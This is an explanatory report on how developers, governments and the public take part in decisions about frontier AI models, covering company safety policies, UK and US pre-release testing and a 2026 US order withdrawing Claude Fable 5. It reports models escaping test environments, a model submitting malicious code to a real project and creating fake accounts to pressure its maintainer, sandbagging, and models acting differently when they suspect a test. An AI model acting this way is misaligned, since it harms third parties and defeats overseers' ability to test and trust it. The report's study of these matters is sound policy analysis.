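# How governments, civil society and users take part in decisions about frontier AI models

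## Who decides about a frontier model, and what outsiders need to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most people use them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks with little supervision. Millions of people use a single model for thousands of purposes, so one company's decision can affect hospitals and government offices in other countries.

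Those decisions concern training, deployment and use. In training, the company decides how large a model to build, what data to use, how to protect the model from theft, and whether to continue if early tests reveal something dangerous. Deployment decisions determine who gets the model and when. A company can release it to everyone, offer it to chosen customers, or keep it for its own staff (internal deployment). Decisions about use come next, and cover which requests the model refuses, which accounts the company bans and which customers get a less restricted version.

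By default the developer makes nearly all of these decisions, and very few people within it have final authority. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a person they name then decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

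Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve. Outside reviewers may publish comments on Anthropic's risk reports, but the company can go ahead whatever they conclude.

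The companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's first version committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version changed the policy substantially, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic now promises delay only in some circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

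Control over how a model is used is a little more dispersed. Businesses that build products on a model set rules for their own customers, and individuals decide what to ask it. Both act within limits that the developer sets and can change.

### The argument for outside information

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether frontier models contribute to discrimination, election interference, cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on how people develop, deploy and use them. Because these choices affect society and the economy, the paper argues, developers should not make them alone. Anyone else who wants to influence the choices needs reliable information, so good governance is partly an information problem. The developer cannot be the only source of that information, even though it knows the most about its model.

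They give two reasons for external scrutiny, which means testing, auditing or research by people the developer does not employ. First, developers may conceal what they know. Tobacco companies held data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, and AI companies face similar temptations when they describe the risks of their own products. Second, developers may miss flaws or prefer not to look for them. A model might do an enormous range of things, and its inner workings are hard to interpret, so even an honest company will not find every important flaw.

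The argument that developers miss faults is stronger than the argument that they conceal them, because it doesn't assume bad faith and has evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. The argument about concealment rests more on analogy and incentives. The paper describes a structural conflict of interest, in which a company competing for market position also judges whether its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff are pressured to narrow their checks or sign off early. However, developers sometimes publish their own failures.

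The weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers should not decide alone, which Anderljung's group asserts more than it argues for. Others have tried to justify it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, hold that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect whole societies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a lack of accountability, because a few executives and officials make high-stakes choices in private meetings and voters cannot remove the executives.

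### Three kinds of information

Anderljung and colleagues single out three things that outsiders need to know about a model: its capabilities, its controllability and its impacts.

Capabilities are the tasks the model can perform, including harmful ones. One example is giving a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses roughly that capability as a test for when a model needs strong safeguards before release.

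Controllability is how reliably a model does what its users and developers intend. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. People worry most about models that are very capable but score badly on controllability.

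Impacts are a model's effects on the world, such as lost jobs or the spread of disinformation. Laboratory tests cannot measure them. To find out how much AI-written disinformation circulates, for instance, researchers would need data from social media companies as well as from the developer.

Evidence on a model's capabilities, controllability and impacts is found in different places, which affects who can collect it. A competent outsider with access to the model can test its capabilities. Much of the evidence on controllability is in logs that only the developer holds, as the Anthropic search illustrates. There may be no record of the model's impacts until somebody sets out to compile one.

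Users, civil society and policymakers would each use this knowledge differently. Users can choose a different product or press a developer to behave better. A law firm that learned how often a model invents court cases, for example, could switch to another. Users can also provide evidence, since they see the model at work every day. A thousand reports of similar strange answers suggest a fault in the model rather than an accident. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the public's ability to raise problems collectively after release as a critical ingredient of any democratic approach to AI.

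Civil society, meaning the nonprofits, academics, journalists, unions and campaign groups outside government and business, can use better information to do research and argue for particular policies or standards. Policymakers can use it to write laws and regulations that fit the actual risks. Information about impacts can also lead a regulator or a company to add safeguards to a model already on sale, or to recall it.

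### What makes scrutiny worth having

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its outside auditors had failed to uncover and report continuing fraud. Anderljung and colleagues cite the case to warn that bad scrutiny can itself do harm by creating a false sense of security. They propose six requirements for scrutiny, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

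Testers may need more access than the chat window that any customer sees, including the model as it was before safety training, earlier and smaller versions of it, facts about the training data, and permission to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Access often depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests models in Britain, has no legal power to compel companies to share them.

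Testers should behave more like scientists than like inspectors with a checklist, trying to break a model's safeguards and find the limits of its abilities. Fixed sets of test questions, or benchmarks, go out of date as models improve. Developers can also game them, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. An AI model may perform differently in a safety test from how it would in real use even if no engineer is dishonest. OpenAI lists this behaviour, called "sandbagging", among its research problems.

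Proportionality means that scrutiny should grow with the danger. A model deserves more scrutiny if it is more capable, has a more novel design, will affect more people, or will be used in medicine or policing where people rely on it. Aviation regulators already do this by examining a new aircraft more closely than a modified old one. Nobody knows what an AI model can do before testing it, so regulators would have to start from a prediction based on earlier models and adjust as results come in.

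Enron is most relevant to independence, because its auditors were too close to management and had reasons not to criticise it. To avoid a repeat, a developer has to give up some control over who scrutinises it, who pays them, what they examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. Control over access alone is enough to block an investigation. Current practice falls well short of this independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests the companies run themselves or on assessors they choose.

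Resources are time, money and computing power. The precedent for allowing too little time is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, partly because its certification was rushed as Boeing raced to match a competitor's deliveries. Brundage and colleagues draw another lesson from the aircraft, that regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, went through six months of evaluation before release, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least that long for every frontier model of the time. By comparison, the voluntary US framework of 2026 gives the government up to 30 days.

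Finally, expertise has to be broad as well as deep. The committee that oversaw Enron's auditor lacked both expertise and resources. No single team can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. On some subjects, especially biological weapons, only a few government bodies may have the necessary knowledge.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Some system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and limits, mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

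### Information, consultation and veto

People who call for public involvement in AI can mean different things. Outsiders may be informed, which means the developer or an independent tester tells them what a model can do and how it behaves. They may be consulted, which means the decision-maker asks for their views before deciding but can ignore them. Or they may have a veto, which means they can stop or reverse the decision.

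Planners have drawn distinctions like this since 1969, when Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation. Officials manage dissent on the bottom rungs, and on the middle rungs they invite comments without sharing power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and treats participation as a distribution of power, "not a count of attendees".

A system card gives outsiders information about a model. Microsoft's AI division went further and consulted the public in September 2026, publishing a draft code of conduct for its models and allowing six weeks for comment. Vetoes are much rarer. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". The exception is a government using its legal powers, as the US government did in June 2026 with its order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

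The 2023 argument directly supports the information level of this scale. Anderljung and colleagues call reliable information "close to a necessary condition" of good governance, and it is hard to imagine safe medicines or aircraft without it. They also call it far from sufficient. A society could learn everything about a model and still have no say over it.

Consultation needs a further justification. The paper already suggests one: outsiders bring expertise and motives that the developer lacks, so asking them will improve the decision. This supports consulting people who know something relevant, but it is a weaker reason to consult the public at large. A better reason to consult the public is that people who bear the consequences have a claim to be heard. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) combines the two reasons, drawing on administrative law, the body of rules for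 government agencies. It holds that public participation improves both the quality and the legitimacy of decisions. Experts also have no agreed definition of the public interest to apply, so *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* emphasizes who decides what the public interest requires and the public's ability to contest the answer.

Consultation can give participants little real influence. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls it "participation-washing" when forums and ethics boards collect criticism while the organisers keep complete control. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a narrower complaint, that when Anthropic used rules gathered from the public, they informed only parts of one stage of training and the rest of the model stayed the same.

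A veto needs the most additional argument, and the strongest is the developer's conflict of interest. A company with a reason to hide a fault also has a reason to release the model despite it. Publishing the fault may discourage the company from acting on that reason, but doesn't remove it. The argument is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. A critical report does little good once thieves have copied a model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that for irreversible decisions, control exists only if someone can step in beforehand. The argument is much weaker for decisions the developer can easily reverse, such as a chatbot's tone. Even at its strongest, it shows only that someone other than the developer should have the last word, without establishing who.

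Anderljung and colleagues note in their list of limitations that scrutiny matters only if it changes important decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more ways to influence developers for this to happen. They do not say what those ways are or who should have them.

Opinion polls show demand for more than the present arrangement, but they do not settle who should decide about a frontier model. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A person who gave either answer could want a regulator with a veto or just an accurate label on the product.

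### Objections and replies

Many engineers doubt that outsiders understand these systems well enough to judge them. That is a reasonable objection to a public vote on whether a safeguard can withstand jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get past it, but a weaker objection to outsiders in general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists who can do this, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. Some of the disputed questions, such as how much harm is acceptable, are not technical, and expertise in machine learning does not answer them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's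 freedom to use it, a remark that Austin quotes with alarm.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that wider access makes leaks and theft more likely, and that nobody can reverse the spread of a model. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), tests of a model's outputs alone detect too few of its risks, while developers worry that deeper access would weaken security. One compromise is "structured access", in which testers work through a controlled interface and never hold a copy of the model. Auditors can also read sensitive papers on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going further and placing evaluators inside the developer. These measures limit how many people see the material, and the public gets the conclusions. Who decides how much to withhold remains in dispute. Anthropic addresses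 this at least partly by asking its outside reviewers to say publicly whether its redactions were reasonable.

Critics' objection that review takes too long has grown stronger since 2023. Six months once looked modest because new drugs and aircraft go through several years of tests. But OpenAI says it now releases improved models more often than ever, and a six-month wait before each release would mean testing models that newer ones had already overtaken. If only conscientious companies submit to review, they also bear a burden that their rivals avoid. The usual replies are to require review of every company, to begin it during training, and to examine companies continuously instead of starting again with each model. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports every three to six months, whatever its release schedule. These measures help little when a model crosses a dangerous threshold between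 reviews, and in that case a delay may be justified. Austin reports that the 86% in the Quinnipiac poll backed independent standards even if they slowed development.

Governments can abuse whatever power they get. In September 2026 President Donald Trump threatened the leading AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had meanwhile opened an inquiry into the industry, and Trump soon afterwards appointed its chairman to a task force that manages relations with the same companies. Austin, who recounts these events, suspects that officials may be using the threat of enforcement to secure faster development. An official with a veto might therefore use it to discourage caution. This risk is a strong objection to a veto that officials can use at their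 discretion, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish test results. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors examine companies while public authorities set standards and punish negligent audits. Purely private arrangements also have problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a joint body to coordinate tests and incident reports, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, but Austin observes that theirs is not backed by a public regulator.

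The hardest concern to answer, which Anderljung's group shares, is that external scrutiny could give false comfort. It will not find every important risk, and people may trust it too much. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise less. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit should state which of four levels of assurance it provides and on what assumptions, and that its conclusions should lapse when those assumptions fail. They would also create a body to audit the auditors. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on people reading beyond the headline result, and a company with a clean report has every reason to quote nothing else.

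### Five questions to ask of any case

How much of a part outsiders had in a particular decision depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What was the decision? It may concern training, deployment or use, and some decisions are much easier to undo than others.
2. Who had the power to make it? This includes anyone who could have stopped or reversed it, whether or not they tried.
3. What did outsiders know? They may have known about the model's capabilities, its controllability or its impacts, and they may have learned of them before the decision or only afterwards.
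4. Who had checked it? The answer may be the developer alone, an evaluator whom the developer chose, or someone with access and independence of their own.
5. What changed as a result? A developer may withdraw a model, amend a policy or publish a document, or it may hear the objections and carry on as before.

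## Government testing before release in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both test frontier models before release, and neither legally requires developers to take part. The British testers publish much of what they find but have no power over what developers do next. American officials refuse to publish the rules they work under, yet in June 2026 they got OpenAI to withhold a major new model from the general public for nearly two weeks.

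### What UK AISI can and cannot do

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One reason for creating a public body, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was that developers' own safety research follows no common standard. The other was that some tests for national security dangers require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

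The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models by agreement with their developers. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let its researchers attack their safeguards, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers provided "deep system access" for this kind of work. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology among the main subjects. It has recently also tested alignment, which is roughly what Anderljung and colleagues call controllability. The institute publishes trend reports, technical papers and blog posts, some of which name the model and give its scores.

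UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models. It also cannot block a release or penalise anyone (*UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers*, 2026). According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without sending it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes putting UK AISI at arm's length from ministers but warns that becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A company may well show more to a researcher than to an official who can stop its launch. That is a fair argument against giving UK AISI a veto, but a weak one against requiring companies to submit their models, because Parliament could impose that duty and still leave the release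 decision with the developer.

### Two cyber tests and their effects

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced that month. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model must find and retrieve a protected piece of data. A "cyber range" is a longer exercise in which the model must carry out a simulated attack with many steps. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on both, and improved more on the ranges.

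A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and another called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work, but a single success is enough to show that the model can carry one out. The results do not seem to have changed who could use the model. Anthropic had already restricted access when it introduced Mythos in early April (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

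In the July 2026 test, UK AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in 10 of them a model had gone outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

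Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of nine in 43 runs for Mythos 5. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The project never accepted it, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had already reached customers in June, so this test came too late to affect its release, but it did change how the testers work. UK AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes extensive work since then to isolate and monitor test systems.

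The UK's AI Security Institute has had more effect on safeguards through less public work, in which its specialists look for vulnerabilities and report them to the developer. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this collaboration, to strengthen developers' systems and to inform governments. Developers made the pre-release fixes that Brundage and colleagues cite, but the institute could not have forced them to. No test described here is known to have changed a release date.

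### When the model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That work looks more broadly at whether a monitor, often a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, can catch the agent doing something wrong. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

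The Volkswagen problem arises if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, because good results would then overstate how safe it is.

The 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test. A model could consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion, but only 4% of cases are left for that comparison.

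Anthropic's own figures leave the same gap. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the company's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewing system judged that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share for three other recent Claude models was 32% to 36%. This measure is stricter than UK AISI's because it counts only cases where treating the situation as a test affected what the model did. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

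The dispute affects how people interpret the July incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but it might disappear in real use if the models had merely recognized that they were being tested.

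Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they rebuilt the July exercise as a simulation to find out why the model had attacked strangers. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

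Similarly, completing a test of ability such as Cooling Tower proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may be holding back. The suspicion that a model is holding back therefore mainly weakens reassuring results, which developers need to justify a release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

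### Executive Order 14409

American testing began much as British testing did, with voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards reduced so that its staff could look for dangerous abilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The public saw less of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

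On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on frontier models gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a two-part review system.

One part is a classified set of benchmarks of a model's capability in cyber operations. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.

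The other part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early to improve their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so a company that followed the whole sequence could wait more than a month before selling the model to everyone else. News reports usually describe the 30 days simply as a period before release.

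The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the standards agency that includes CAISI, and does not name the department among those who advise the NSA's director on which models are covered. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one significant. Federal agencies normally publish proposed standards for comment, but they will not do so for classified criteria, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

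One reason to put the NSA in charge is the one Britain gave in 2023, that the people who know most about cyberattacks work in secret. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model on the grounds that it could help someone make a biological weapon or that its developer could not reliably control it. UK AISI tests for both risks. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

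The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this partnership with the "top-down regulatory approach" of the Biden administration.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

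Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI was then about to release GPT-5.6 and had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to make the model available to everyone that day. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first recipients as entities the federal government had vetted. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

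Formally, OpenAI still decided who could have GPT-5.6 and when, since it acted on a request. In practice, the US government had a say that UK AISI has never had, and it delayed most customers' access by about twelve days. Officials had examined at least what OpenAI showed them, but outsiders did not learn what worried them or what satisfied them in July. The framework meant to govern such reviews was still more than a month from completion.

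Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single one does. The government sets a standard that models must meet, influences who gets them early and tells companies when they may launch. Conner sees the export controls on Anthropic as a threat to any company that considers refusing. He says OpenAI agreed to the limits "voluntarily" two weeks after seeing what a government order had done to its rival.

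People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced its limits, called the system a preapproval regime and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without statutory authority, that the order invoked none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. This may be correct, but it helps only a company willing to sue, and if a company agrees to a request, there is no requirement for a judge to strike down.

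"Licensing" is too strong a term legally, because OpenAI could have refused, but it roughly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. The company showed officials the model, accepted their limits and launched widely once they agreed. An ordinary licence would at least have come with conditions the applicant could read and a way to appeal.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official acknowledged that the document was not classified but told reporters this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff went through it with a group of companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*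 (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. In the terms of the previous section, the government consulted the largest developers without even informing the public.

Most public information about the framework comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Various officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

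Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that companies left out of the process worry that customers may come to prefer "government-approved" models from the big developers. Makers of open models also do not know whether they could submit theirs for testing.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could cut off the voluntary access that UK AISI depends on. Any such ban is not complete, because the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release, months after the White House finished the framework.

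On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September and sought a preliminary injunction to speed up the release. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, the terms on which companies participate, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the programme. It also asks for records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government set up under the same order. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

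The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports. The list that officials had to file with their refusal describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May, also withheld, as the legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared to receive a model before release. So the practice that began around the time of GPT-5.6 was still going on in the autumn.

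Officials justify withholding the framework partly by citing a national security exemption that protects properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless someone classified all or part of it afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed in early November.

### How much secrecy the reviews need

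Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its benchmarks, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities American experts fear most. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find a powerful hacking tool. The government also says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which a company might stop sharing if they became public.

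The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules of procedure. An enemy gains little from knowing who runs a review, what a developer must hand over or what happens if the developer refuses, and the order already made the 30-day limit public. The seven pages might mix such rules with sensitive details, such as how companies must store a model. The usual remedy is to black out those details, but the government says it cannot separate any part of the records for release.

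Secrecy prevents the public from checking whether the reviewers are fair. Conner imagines an administration naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the White House promises in its fact sheet that the administration does not pick winners and losers, but voters cannot verify that promise without the criteria or the names. Protect Democracy argues that Congress and the courts cannot oversee a programme whose terms they have not seen or review actions they cannot identify.

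Outsiders also cannot tell how competent the reviewers are, and the British incident in July shows why this matters. UK AISI's specialists set up a test in which models attacked real people. They published an account a week after noticing the problem, which allowed Anthropic to do its own analysis and others to criticise the test's design. If NSA staff made a similar mistake with a covered model, no published rule would require them to tell anyone outside the government.

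Congress and the courts can supervise the reviewers without full publication. Members of Congress can read classified material, and a judge in the Protect Democracy case can inspect the withheld pages in private. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's readers in August that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

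## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without the choice that Executive Order 14409 gives developers. The US government had never before used such controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The controls lasted 18 days.

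### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with strong safeguards meant to stop people from using the model's hacking skills. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

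Relations between Anthropic and US officials were already tense. Weeks earlier Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations due to join Glasswing, and it later told them of about 50 more. Officials suspected one member, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off the company's access at their request. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the Post's account makes Amazon's part in the affair look less decisive.

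Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. They reported this to Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion of the model.

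According to the Anthropic source, officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The formal directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

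The government and Anthropic describe that day differently. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. Anthropic's side says it had no warning before the ultimatum that the government saw a threat. Even by the officials' account, less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown.

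### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

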